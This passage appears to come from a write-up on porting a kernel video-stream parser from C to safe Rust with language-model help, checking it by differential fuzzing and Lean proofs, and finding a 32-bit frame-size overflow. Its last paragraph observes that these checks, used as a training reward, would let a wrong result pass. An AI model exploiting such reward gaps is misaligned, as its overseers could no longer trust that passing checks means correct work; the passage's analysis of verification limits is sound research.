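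The team used language models to help copy this parser out of the kernel and rewrite it in safe Rust. A fuzzer then gave both versions the same inputs and compared the results. Some differed because the team had compiled the C code without the option the kernel uses to define what happens when a number grows too large. After the team added the option, 54,019 runs showed no differences and reached 93% branch coverage, as measured by the fuzzer. The team also put the old flaw back into both versions to check that the set-up could detect it. The C code wrote out of bounds, which AddressSanitizer caught, and the Rust code stopped safely.

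Next, a tool translated the Rust code into Lean. The team proved that no input can cause undefined behaviour, a result that follows largely from the use of safe Rust. They also proved that the counting pass never counts fewer entries than the second pass stores, the rule that the 2024 flaw had broken. An AI prover had shown that their first version of this claim was false, because a running total in it could overflow, so they added the missing limits and proved the corrected claim. When Klaus wrote, they had not yet proved that the parser never panics on well-formed input.

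The comparison also drew attention to the video frame size, on which both versions agreed. The driver calculates it by multiplying bits per pixel, width and height, then dividing by 8. It uses 32-bit arithmetic, so the product can wrap round. If a camera reports 32 bits per pixel and 16,384 by 8,192 pixels, the product is exactly 2^32, which wraps to 0, although the frame needs about 537 million bytes. Klaus traced how the kernel uses the frame size and found no way to corrupt memory with it, but a size of 0 makes the video queue set-up fail, and on some kernels the consequences are worse.

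If these checks had been a training reward, the Rust version that recorded the wrong size would not have been penalised for the error. It matched the C code on every input tried, and the wrong size broke neither the rule against undefined behaviour nor the rule about counting. To penalise the error, someone would have had to specify that the recorded size must equal the true product divided by 8, however large the product is.
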